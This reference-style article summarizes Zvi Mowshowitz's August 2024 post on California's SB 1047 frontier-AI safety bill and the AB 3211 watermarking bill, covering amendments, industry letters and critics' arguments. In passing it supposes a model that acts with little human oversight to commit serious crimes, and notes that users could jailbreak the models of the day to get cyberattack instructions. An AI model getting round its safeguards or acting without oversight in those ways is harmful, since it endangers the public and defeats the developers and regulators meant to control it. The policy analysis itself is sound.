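# Zvi Mowshowitz's "SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211"

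## SB 1047 as it stood when the post was written

"SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211" is a blog post that Zvi Mowshowitz published on 27 August 2024 about two bills then before the California Legislature. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write, publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes. AB 3211 was about marking AI-generated media. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, best known for its long weekly round-ups of AI news. He supported SB 1047, but Dean Ball, who opposed the bill in his own newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, called him "consistently thoughtful and probing" in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*.

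The Legislature's session ended on 31 August, and any bill that had not passed both houses by then would die. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills that reached him, according to *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), by Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047. Newsom would probably decide the bill's fate, since California's legislators "never override a veto", as Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78*, his weekly post from just before this one. Only days remained to sway the Assembly, and several companies and public figures commented on the bill, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

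The post collects and answers those statements. For the merits of SB 1047, Mowshowitz refers readers to his *Guide to SB 1047*, which he published on 20 August after reading the whole amended text, instead of arguing them again. He calls this habit RTFB, for "read the bill", and expects it of others, so he gives no credit to objections to clauses that Wiener had already deleted.

### From the February draft to the August amendments

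Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May. The dates come from a tracking page under the bill's official title, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The early text reached any model trained on more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of how much computing went into a model). It also reached any model that performed about as well as 10^26 operations would have bought in 2024, as Mowshowitz explained in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. A new state body would have overseen the developers, according to an April analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Hardly anyone paid attention at first. Then a wave of objections broke on Twitter and Substack within about a week, as Mowshowitz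 recounted in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*

Wiener replaced the bill's performance clause with a $100 million cost test. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), he did so because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold based only on the number of operations would eventually have covered small companies. The 16 May version had let one company modify another's model indefinitely without taking on any of the liability, which Brookings counts among the bill's real problems. An early fix, which Mowshowitz called "The Big Fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, moved responsibility to whoever fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the original computing. At a June hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener also agreed to remove the "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers skip most duties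 for models they could show to be safe.

The largest changes came on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Wiener said they took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The table follows the fullest account of the changes, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill.

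| Subject | Before 15 August | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; an existing agency sets thresholds and audit rules under a nine-member board |
| Fines on developers | Possible before any harm | Only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents sent to public agencies |
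| Fine-tunes | No fixed dollar minimum | A permanent floor of $10 million |
| Safety plans and audits | Full copies to the Division | Redacted copies to the public, full copies to the attorney general on request |

Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the caution a prudent person would use in the circumstances, weighing costs against benefits. A driver who speeds through a stop sign at night without headlights has failed to take reasonable care. The standard replaced "reasonable assurance", which the bill had said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Opponents had wrongly attacked that phrase as a demand for proof that nothing could go wrong. Courts have far more experience with reasonable care, and Brookings expected the change to bring somewhat less rigour on safety and more legal predictability.

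The changes removed fines before harm occurs, which Mowshowitz regarded as a huge concession, and a rather scary one where the potential harm is a catastrophe. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers, but the loss of those fines is hard to reconcile with the claim that the changes were mostly optics.

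### What developers would have had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed nearly all its duties on developers of covered models. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tune (further training of an existing model on new data) was covered if it started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would change only with inflation.

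The compute and cost thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Below that price, $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations, so the cost threshold alone determines who falls under the law. For fine-tunes, the thresholds coincide at about 33 cents. Mowshowitz was confident that the price would fall below one dollar by 2027. After that, the agency could narrow the law's reach by raising the compute thresholds, but lowering them would have no effect.

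The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of critical harm: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Calvin gives the example of a model that pieces together obscure but public virology papers into a usable weapon. That harm would still count, because only an expert could piece the papers together without the model.

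Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and put in place a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to describe safeguards, a testing procedure, the conditions for a shutdown and how the SSP could be changed, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. It also had to address what other people might do to the model after training. A senior employee had to be responsible for carrying it out. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, review the SSP every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

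Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill forbade release. Under the text as passed, developers had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and keep the records. They had to send the risk assessment to the attorney general in a statement of compliance, due within 30 days of release and every year afterwards. The *Guide* slightly overstates these duties when it says that developers must publish their test results and a risk assessment.

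Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance each year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a model acting without a user's request.

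The shutdown duty drew more public controversy than any other. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would kill open-source AI, because developers who release a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies. Final amendments limited the duty to training runs and to copies the developer controls. Mowshowitz treats the objection as either misinformed or dishonest. Brookings is fairer to Li. The June wording attached the phrase "controlled by a developer" to derivatives of a model but not to the model itself, so her reading had some basis at the time.

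According to the *Guide*, anyone who spends more than $10 million on a fine-tune and passes the operation count is responsible for the result; otherwise, the original developer is. But the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies that stay under 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out cheaper fine-tunes, for which the original developer was supposed to remain responsible. This looks like a drafting error, and probably a minor one, since the SSP had to cover later fine-tuning anyway.

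The bill barred developers from retaliating against employees who took evidence of a violation, or of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. This protection also covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. The bill also required developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, open to contractors' staff, and to send monthly updates to anyone who raised a concern.

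The know-your-customer (KYC) rules applied to operators of large computing clusters, whether or not they developed AI themselves. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to shut the work down. The rules covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

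### Penalties before and after harm

Suppose a developer trains a model with $200 million of computing and omits a safeguard it promised in its SSP, and an attacker then uses the model to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. If a court finds that the violation caused the harm, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the computing cost, or $20 million. For a later violation, the maximum is 30 percent, or $60 million. The developer would also owe damages, which in this case would be much larger than the fine, and possibly punitive damages and legal fees. The victims can still sue separately.

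Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a developer could be fined for a violation that caused any death, injury or damage to property, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, although the *Guide*'s short version ties fines to critical harms. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the SSP, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models, and how seriously the developer had investigated the risks.

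Before harm or imminent risk, the main remedy was an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The bill did not make injunctions conditional on a critical harm that was imminent or had happened, so Brookings goes too far in saying the attorney general could sue only then. But California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar that Calvin called "high but reachable when truly necessary". Some smaller fines also required no harm, including those for cluster operators who broke the KYC rules and auditors who lied, which ran up to $50,000 for a first violation and were capped at $10 million for a related series.

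### The argument of the *Guide*

"At heart, the bill is a transparency bill", Mowshowitz wrote, and most of his case follows from that. A company whose negligence causes a disaster can already expect to lose in court. SB 1047 would have added a written plan that critics could read before anything went wrong, so they could press for a better one. In a bad enough case, the attorney general could ask for an injunction. After a disaster, plaintiffs could compare what the company did with its written promise and an audit. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the host adopted Mowshowitz's description of the bill and said he would sign it if he were governor.

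The description is accurate for the plans and audits but less so for the tests, whose results would have stayed in the developer's files. Outsiders could therefore have judged what a company intended more easily than what it had found.

Mowshowitz also argues that if carelessness is already unlawful, SB 1047 bans nothing, since any business plan was either unlawful before the bill or remains lawful after it. This counters opponents' claim that the bill outlawed open models. It works less well against complaints about cost, because a new plaintiff with state resources makes lawsuits more likely, and careful companies sometimes have to defend themselves too. He answers the complaint about direct expense better, putting a yearly audit at under 1 percent of a model's training cost and citing a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit for less than $500,000.

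Some critics wanted the law to apply to models with dangerous abilities, whatever they cost. Mowshowitz thought the cost of computing only determined who had to test for those abilities. A developer above the threshold would have to test, and would have little more to do if it found none. Everyone else could ignore the law. He thought a benchmark score would be a worse threshold because it might measure the wrong ability and a developer could easily train a model to fail it. He granted that the numbers were somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. The harder problem, which he mentions only among the complaints that the bill was too weak, is that a dangerous model may come to cost less than $100 million as prices fall and methods improve. The fixed threshold that protects small companies from the law would also exempt such a model.

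The *Guide* ends with three "good" reasons to oppose the bill. The first is believing that future models pose no risk of catastrophic or existential harm. The second is opposing nearly all regulation on libertarian principle and not finding this case exceptional enough to support it. The third is believing that AI companies should go ahead even where they negligently enable catastrophes, because the benefits are larger.

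Ball's objection doesn't fit neatly into any of these. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he conceded that if the feared dangers were established, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with them. He did not believe they had been established, and wrote that "public policy should react to known facts". His objection concerns how much evidence a legislature needs, and a person can share it while thinking catastrophe quite possible. Mowshowitz's reply, in the *Guide*'s answer to the charge that it was too early to regulate, is that when a technology improves this fast, any action comes either too early or too late, and that a law passed in a hurry after a disaster would be much harsher. He also thought a government would learn the facts through disclosure. He acknowledged that someone might simply estimate far higher compliance costs and far lower benefits than he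 did, and accepted that he could be wrong about both.

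## The last positions on SB 1047 and Mowshowitz's answers

### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, arguing that rules for the most advanced models belong in federal law. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, praised the bill's focus on safety but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise and that a state recruiting from the same small pool of specialists would spread them thinner. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and founders out of California.

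Mowshowitz found one real criticism in OpenAI's four-page letter, that SB 1047 was a state bill. He agreed that a federal law would be better, but supported SB 1047 because he did not expect Congress to pass anything like it soon. He dismissed the rest of the letter as borrowed talking points that did not explain how the bill would cause harm, and said that OpenAI named no provision it thought would do so.

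Mowshowitz is nearly right. Kwon does name provisions: the SSPs, enforcement by the attorney general and the new Board of Frontier Models. But he objects to each because a state would run it. Kwon never argues that developers shouldn't have to write an SSP, or that reasonable care is the wrong standard. Mowshowitz overlooks one mechanism, the competition for scarce experts. This is a real problem in principle, but it was probably small by then, because six days earlier Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division, the new agency that would have needed those experts most.

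Kwon took the warning about companies leaving from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. On 7 August, before the last amendments, she wrote of "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions". On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the changes had added "flexibility and clarity", though they still found substantial problems. OpenAI wrote two days later and quoted the earlier letter. In the *Guide*, Mowshowitz offers to bet that startups will not leave. He argues that the bill could hurt them only if it kept a frontier model off the market, which would affect a startup in Texas just as much. This does not answer Lofgren's other warning, that developers might not release models in California.

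Mowshowitz proposed a test of whether jurisdiction was OpenAI's whole objection. He asked whether OpenAI would support SB 1047 as a federal law if the only other changes were to give the state's responsibilities to the US AI Safety Institute, the standards agency NIST and the Department of Justice, and to fund a national computing cluster instead of a Californian one. A yes would mean that OpenAI accepted every duty in the bill and could lobby Congress for them, while a no would mean that it had objections it had left out of the letter.

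The examples of federal progress in Kwon's letter are much milder than SB 1047. As he describes them, the bills he endorsed would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widen access to research computing and strengthen AI education. None would require developers to publish a safety plan. This only weakly suggests that the answer to the question is "no", since a company can only endorse bills that exist. Kwon also left states a role on narrower subjects such as deepfakes, which is relevant to OpenAI's support for AB 3211.

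### Anthropic's letter and the 75 percent count

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on the same day and took a different view of Congress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the federal government might in theory handle these risks best, but he feared that Congress would not act in time, since serious misuse in cyberattacks or biology might be only one to three years away. He judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said Anthropic was not certain of this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said publicly that the letter was not an endorsement.

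Amodei put honesty first among the bill's benefits. Several leading developers already had plans resembling an SSP, but others had none or were vague about them, and nothing stopped a company from misdescribing its plan or its test results. SB 1047 would require each company to have a plan and hold it accountable for describing that plan truthfully, while leaving the details to the company. The bill would also make clear that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models. It would tie that liability to the quality of the SSP, which would give companies a reason to invest in finding out which safeguards work. Amodei thought a company like his could feasibly bear the cost of compliance.

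Amodei worried most about enforcement. Auditors working under binding state rules would have to judge compliance with even the open-ended duty of reasonable care, and the attorney general could still seek early injunctions. He also listed the know-your-customer rules, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections as problems the amendments had not addressed. He expected all these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

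A week before the post, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78* that public support for the bill from Anthropic would raise his opinion of the company, neutrality would lower his trust in it, and opposition would lead him to see its policy staff as untrustworthy and opposed to safety. Anthropic's letter fell between support and neutrality. He thanked the company for it and thought its details would have suited a full endorsement, but he wished Anthropic were a company from which such a letter would be disappointing.

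Mowshowitz disputed one sentence from Amodei, which placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He estimated that Anthropic had received at least 75 percent of what it asked for, weighted by importance. Anthropic (2024) had made its requests on 23 July in a "Support if Amended" letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, promising support only if the Legislature adopted all of them.

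In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz counted three of the six major requests as met, because the bill now made the SSP a factor in judging reasonable care and dropped both the Frontier Model Division and a rule on uniform prices for computing. He counted the requests on pre-harm enforcement and whistleblowers as mostly met, and the request to remove the KYC rules as refused. Of the nine minor requests, he counted five as met, three as partly met, and one, for a longer deadline to report incidents, as refused.

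Any percentage depends on how much weight "mostly" and "partly" are given. The weights below are only illustrative, and every request within a column counts equally.

| Way of counting | Six major requests | Nine minor requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only requests met in full | 50% | 56% |
| "Mostly" = 0.75, "partly" = 0.5 | 75% | 72% |
| Same weights, four verdicts revised | 54% | 61% |

The last row revises four of Mowshowitz's verdicts that look generous. Anthropic wanted to protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements or a breach of the SSP, but the final bill still protected reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm, so that request scores zero. The Frontier Model Division was gone, but some of its powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency, so half a point is fairer than a full one. Anthropic had also asked for looser rules on reproducible tests and for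 the deletion of the catch-all category of "other grave harms", but the final text still required tests that outsiders could repeat and kept the catch-all. With these revisions, "halfway" looks fair, if slightly low. Mowshowitz's figure follows from his own verdicts, and he said he was weighting by what seemed important to him.

Mowshowitz also defended the refusals. The 72-hour deadline matched an existing one for cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic considered the KYC rules a duplicate of federal requirements, but those depended on an executive order by President Biden that Mowshowitz thought had an even chance of disappearing within months.

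### Acting before harm

The deeper disagreement was about pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic said its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. In July, it wrote that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily demand the wrong precautions in a field where best practice was still a research problem. It preferred to let companies choose their safeguards and hold them liable if a catastrophe followed from a plan that fell short of best practice.

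Mowshowitz found this baffling from Anthropic, which believes very powerful AI is near. He overstates its position when he says it wants the state to rely purely on deterrence until something goes horribly wrong, however irresponsible a developer is. Anthropic's July proposal kept pre-harm enforcement against companies that failed to write, publish or follow an SSP or lied about one, and against imminent catastrophic risks. It ruled out suing a company merely because its plan wasn't good enough.

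A company can honestly follow a bad plan, though, and then only the fear of liability restrains it. That fear is limited by what the company can lose. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion. The developer can pay for a disaster that costs $1 billion, so it has good reason to prevent one. If the disaster costs $400 billion, the developer can still lose only $5 billion, or 1.25 percent of the damage. The commenter wanted penalties for creating the risk itself, like those nuclear plants pay for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. Deterrence might still work if several smaller disasters came well before the large one, or, as another commenter suggested, if the law required insurance.

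Anthropic's own timeline adds to the difficulty. Amodei thought serious misuse was possible within one to three years and that detailed rules might make sense in two or three, so the misuse could come before the rules. He also asked for "very adaptable" regulation. Mowshowitz replied that this is hard to combine with so much fear of how officials might adapt it.

By late August the two sides disagreed about less than their language suggests. The amendments had removed most fines that could be imposed before harm occurred, leaving injunctions and audits, and California's courts set a high bar for injunctions. Anthropic's fear of overreach therefore looks exaggerated. But Mowshowitz's objection to relying on deterrence also counts against the bill he was supporting. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, complained that the state could now use the bill "only after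 something really bad happens". Mowshowitz granted that the new version would do less good than the old one, but thought it had a better ratio of benefits to costs and a better chance of passing.

### Musk, two editorials and the investors

Elon Musk backed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, according to Hetzner's *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024). The law would probably have applied to his company, xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Mowshowitz took his hesitation as a sign of sincerity and pointed to Musk's long record of worrying about AI. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that Musk had left California and now wanted to hurt it, though xAI was still in the state.

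Mowshowitz also said that neither of two editorials on the bill dealt with its details. This is unfair to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), which correctly describes the testing duty, the reasonable care standard and the whistleblower protections, although it bases its case for passing the bill on Congress's broader failure to regulate technology companies. The Economist opposed the bill. By Mowshowitz's account, it called belief in catastrophic harm "quasi-religious" without giving an argument, and asked for rules on more ordinary harms instead.

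Venture capitalists had lobbied openly against SB 1047. Their trade body, NVCA (2024), told the Assembly on 6 August that the bill "could stifle innovation". Mowshowitz makes the more serious charge that investors and their circle punish anyone in Silicon Valley who supports even mild safety measures.

Mowshowitz cites evidence of threats. After Anthropic's letter, an opponent of the bill called for boycotting the company in a message viewed more than 600,000 times. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that "your API customers will notice how decelerationist you are", meaning that businesses building on a company's models would object to its wish to slow AI down. Brian Chau, who also opposed the bill, said this kind of hostility made him uncomfortable. Aidan McLau, the founder of an AI company, described his support for the bill as "coming out of the closet" and spoke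 of a stigma among founders.

The post does not name a company that lost an investor or a customer over SB 1047, so the claim that dissenters risk their funding is an inference from the threats. The claim that Andreessen Horowitz spread falsehoods deliberately is also an inference. Brookings documented misrepresentations of the bill, but people also repeat false claims out of carelessness or because they have read an old draft. Mowshowitz himself describes what looks more like confusion than calculation when he says that opponents got the limited duty exemption removed, presumably without realising that it narrowed the bill.

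### Ball's burden of proof

Some critics changed their minds after the August amendments. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said that successive versions had resolved his two main concerns, though he did not fully support the bill. Samuel Hammond, who had thought it went too far, called it "very reasonable". Dean Ball stayed opposed, and his case is the strongest that Mowshowitz answers.

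Ball argues that policy should react to known facts, and in *SB 1047 is Amended*, published on Hyperdimensional, he explains what he thinks is at stake. He asks readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He thinks everyone knows computing would be worse for it, even if nobody can say exactly how. Open-source software flourished under broad waivers of liability, and he considers weakening those even a little a radical step that may lead to further ones. He therefore thinks the bill's supporters bear a high burden of proof. He grants that warnings from eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton are evidence, but thinks they are nowhere near enough.

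The comparison is exaggerated, because SB 1047 punished carelessness and did not make developers responsible for every major harm. It also depends on a model being like a computer, which Anthropic had denied in July. A laptop's manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using it to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help.

Ball's best reply is that this training fails in practice. Users could "jailbreak" nearly all the models of the day, getting around their safeguards to obtain instructions for a cyberattack. This makes it unclear what reasonable care requires, and Ball feared that courts would hold developers liable whatever precautions they took. In the *Guide*, Mowshowitz answers that a developer who cannot prevent jailbreaks should test the model on the assumption that some users will succeed. He adds in *AI #78* that a developer would be liable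 only if its carelessness made the difference to the outcome. This answers the fear of automatic liability, but a company still wouldn't know in advance how much testing a court will consider enough.

Ball also worried that developers who test models with federal agencies would have to give classified material to California's attorney general. The bill exempted work where the bill's requirements would conflict with a federal contract, which addressed at least part of that problem.

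A hypothetical example illustrates the *Guide*'s reply about acting too early or too late. If a dangerous ability doubled every six months, a legislature that waited until the ability reached an eighth of the critical level would have eighteen months left. SB 1047's audits would have begun nearly two years after Wiener introduced the bill. If legislators wait for clear evidence, the rules could therefore take effect after the danger has arrived.

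But the argument assumes that the curve leads to danger, which Ball doubts, and it would support early action against any fast-growing technology. It also needs the premise that an early law does little harm if the danger never comes. Mowshowitz accepts this premise because the bill's direct burdens were light and fell on a few rich companies, while Ball rejects it because he counts the precedent as a harm, so better evidence about AI would settle only part of their disagreement.

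Ball suspected that the bill served the egos of legislators and civil servants, and Mowshowitz replied that he had direct evidence to the contrary. Mowshowitz also concluded that Ball would have found reasons to oppose any bill of this kind from California. Ball's own account counts somewhat against that conclusion, since he had found Anthropic's July proposals sensible and hoped for a compromise.

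Commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, one reader regretted that political fights had drawn attention away from how SB 1047 would reduce the risk. SSPs might help outsiders notice dangerous abilities, the reader wrote, but a company whose AI could do original AI research might play down that ability in its description. Whistleblowers would have a clear channel, but officials might lack the time or technical knowledge to act on their reports. The reader still thought the bill was a step in the right direction, and wanted its supporters to spell out what else governments would have to build for it to work.

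## AB 3211 before and after its August rewrite

Mowshowitz had not planned to write about AB 3211. He did so when Reuters reported that OpenAI supported it, days after the company had told Wiener that rules for frontier models belong in federal law. Adobe and Microsoft also supported the bill.

Buffy Wicks, a Democratic assemblymember from the East Bay, wrote AB 3211 to help people tell AI-generated media from real recordings. She was worried about scams, fake intimate images and election disinformation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a voice like President Biden's advised them not to vote in the primary. The committee also described the reverse problem, the "liar's dividend", in which someone can dismiss a genuine recording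 as fake because people know how good fakes are.

Wicks's remedy was provenance data, a record of where a file came from and how it has changed. A company that runs an image generator can write this record into the file as metadata, hide it in the picture as a watermark, or keep a digital fingerprint (a short value computed from the file) in a database. A social network then reads the record and shows its users a label. Cameras and phones would also create provenance data for genuine recordings.

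An AI image's provenance record is easy to lose, because a screenshot carries none of the original's metadata. Industry groups told the Senate committee that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and had inserted fake watermarks into images. Wicks replied that no system is perfect, but her bill would still make deception much harder.

### The version that passed the Assembly

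The Assembly passed the bill by 62 votes to 0 on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). The version it passed, dated 18 April, applied to anyone who made a generative AI system, even an individual, whereas SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. Everything the system produced, including text, needed a watermark that was "imperceptible" and "maximally indelible", meaning as hard to remove as the state of the art allowed. Chatbots had to get users to acknowledge, before each conversation, that they were talking to an AI. Websites and apps with a million Californian users had to label both human and AI content, and to ask everyone who uploaded something whether AI had produced or significantly modified it.

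Trade groups called this infeasible, although TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024) agreed with the aim of greater trust in online content. In an earlier letter, included in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), they warned that people would start to ignore labels they saw everywhere. By June, Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, also opposed the bill and wanted Wicks to focus on the most troublesome content.

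Mowshowitz inferred little from the unanimous vote. He guessed that most members vote for nearly anything that reaches the floor and count on Newsom to veto the bad bills.

### The warnings in July

Dean Ball drew attention to the bill in Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill*. He wrote that, unlike SB 1047, AB 3211 was "not fundamentally wrong about anything". He objected that it pursued a single goal and ignored the effects on everything else. Under the bill, a graduate student whose model predicts DNA sequences would have to watermark them, which might mean altering a new organism's genome just to label it.

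He also thought the meaning of "maximally indelible" could keep changing. The bill didn't make clear whether, or how quickly, everyone would have to switch if the industry agreed on a standard by July 2026 and somebody invented a tougher watermark six months later. In June, Wicks had also added a duty to keep a searchable database with a fingerprint of every output that people could mistake for human work. Ball considered this impossible for open models, because their developers never see what users make with them. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, he suggested that Wicks shelve the bill and return the next year with a narrower one.

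The June text of AB 3211 required platforms to label content without readable provenance data as being of unknown provenance. Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to predict that a platform would label a fake authentic if a forger stripped its watermark before uploading it. The forger might have gotten a better label by lying when the platform asked about the file, but Wicks dropped that question from the bill in August.

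Mowshowitz quoted Ball in *RTFB: California's AB 3211* and went further, calling it "a stunningly terrible bill" that would ban nearly all the generative AI then in use. His argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who offered a generative AI system had to put a maximally indelible watermark in its output.
2. Existing systems did not do this.
3. A provider could keep offering an older system without a watermark only by meeting one of two conditions. It could publish a detector that recognised the system's output with at least 99 percent accuracy, as measured by an independent auditor. Or it could publish research to "definitively demonstrate" that the system could not produce content people might mistake for authentic human work.
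4. Nobody knew how to build such a detector, and every language or image model worth using can produce realistic content. Providers would therefore have to withdraw their existing systems.

A company can often add a watermark to a system it already has, though this claim assumes otherwise. Software can mark an image after the model has made it, and a company that runs a language model on its own servers can add a pattern to the text as the model generates it, without retraining the model. Open models are harder to watermark because people run their own copies and can switch the marking off. The April text barred download sites from offering any system that did not place a watermark, so "ban" is close to the truth for open models.

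The 99 percent test was also badly defined. If one in a hundred of the auditor's samples came from the provider's system, a detector that always returned "no" would be 99 percent accurate.

In July, Mowshowitz broke his own rule about reading the current text. He attacked AB 3211's exemption for older systems, its 24-hour deadline for reporting watermark failures and the size of its fines, but Wicks had already changed all three. The California Legislature's marked-up draft of 10 June shows that she deleted the exemption and extended the deadline to 96 hours, and she cut the fines on 24 June. His post also quotes a definition that she had changed on 24 June, with the deleted word "network" run into its replacement, so he was probably copying from a comparison of two drafts and mistook old wording for new.

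The mistake only slightly weakens his main argument. Without the exemption, older systems could not avoid the watermark requirement, although their providers now had until July 2026 to comply. The mistake matters more for the fines, because the provision behind the $7 billion penalty he imagined for Meta had been removed from the bill weeks earlier.

### What the rewrite changed

Wicks rewrote the bill on 22 August and amended it again the next day. The table compares the text the Assembly had passed with the final text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024).

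| Subject | 18 April | 23 August |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Images, video, audio, text and other digital content | Images, video and audio; text apparently left out |
| AI systems | All generative systems | Those able to produce content that falsely appears to depict real people, objects, places or events |
| Marking | "Maximally indelible" watermark | Provenance data that is difficult to remove or separate from the content |
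| Detection tool | Downloadable decoder for the provider's own output | Public tool from the provider or a third party |
| Platform labels | Whether each item is synthetic, partly synthetic, authentic or unmarked | Any provenance data found in synthetic content; "unknown provenance" where there is none |
| User declarations | For every upload | None |
| Sites hosting AI systems | May not offer systems that don't watermark | May not offer systems that don't let providers apply provenance data |
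| Cameras and recorders | Two optional watermarks, one of them on by default | Optional provenance data, without personal details by default |
| Maximum fine | $1 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $100,000 per violation if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 |

The rewrite also removed the chatbot acknowledgements, the fingerprint databases and the spoken notices at the beginning and end of every audio clip. The new marking standard largely answered Ball's complaint about a moving target, since providers could take account of the quality of their output and follow widely accepted industry standards. Mowshowitz noticed that the bill still set no minimum size for AI providers, but the rewrite raised the threshold for platforms to two million monthly users in California.

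The fines, which his list of changes leaves out, fell in two stages, first to $500,000 for deliberate or grossly negligent violations and $50,000 for others, and then on 23 August to the figures in the table. To reach $7 billion at the new rate, the Department of Technology would have had to find Meta guilty of 70,000 deliberate violations. A count that high was conceivable because the bill never defined a violation. If each unmarked image counted as one, a company that accidentally failed to mark a million images could in theory owe $25 billion. A court would be unlikely to allow a fine that large, but $100,000 was not a cap on the total a company could owe.

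Mowshowitz wrote that the old bill made "internet hosting platforms" responsible for indelible watermarks, which sounds like a rule for any site that stores pictures. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the August post replied that the duty fell on sites that offer AI systems, and that these sites only had to let providers apply provenance data. The commenter was right about which sites both versions covered, but the lighter duty was new in August. The old bill, which Mowshowitz was describing, required those sites to reject AI systems without maximally indelible watermarks.

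The rewrite left unclear what the developer of an open model is responsible for once other people have copies. In July, Mowshowitz guessed that anyone who substantially modified a model would become responsible for it, because the bill counted that person as a provider. The August text kept that definition but still didn't specify whether switching off the marking alone would count as a substantial modification.

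### Whether the bill still covered text

Mowshowitz calls the removal of text from the bill's coverage the "huge obvious change". If he is right, the bill lost its least practical demand, but the wording is less clear than he suggests. The August version defines synthetic content as "information, including images, videos, and audio", and lawyers usually take "including" to introduce examples. On that reading, an AI-written essay still counts because it is information that an AI system produced. The definition of nonsynthetic content, by contrast, covers only images, videos or audio that a person has recorded.

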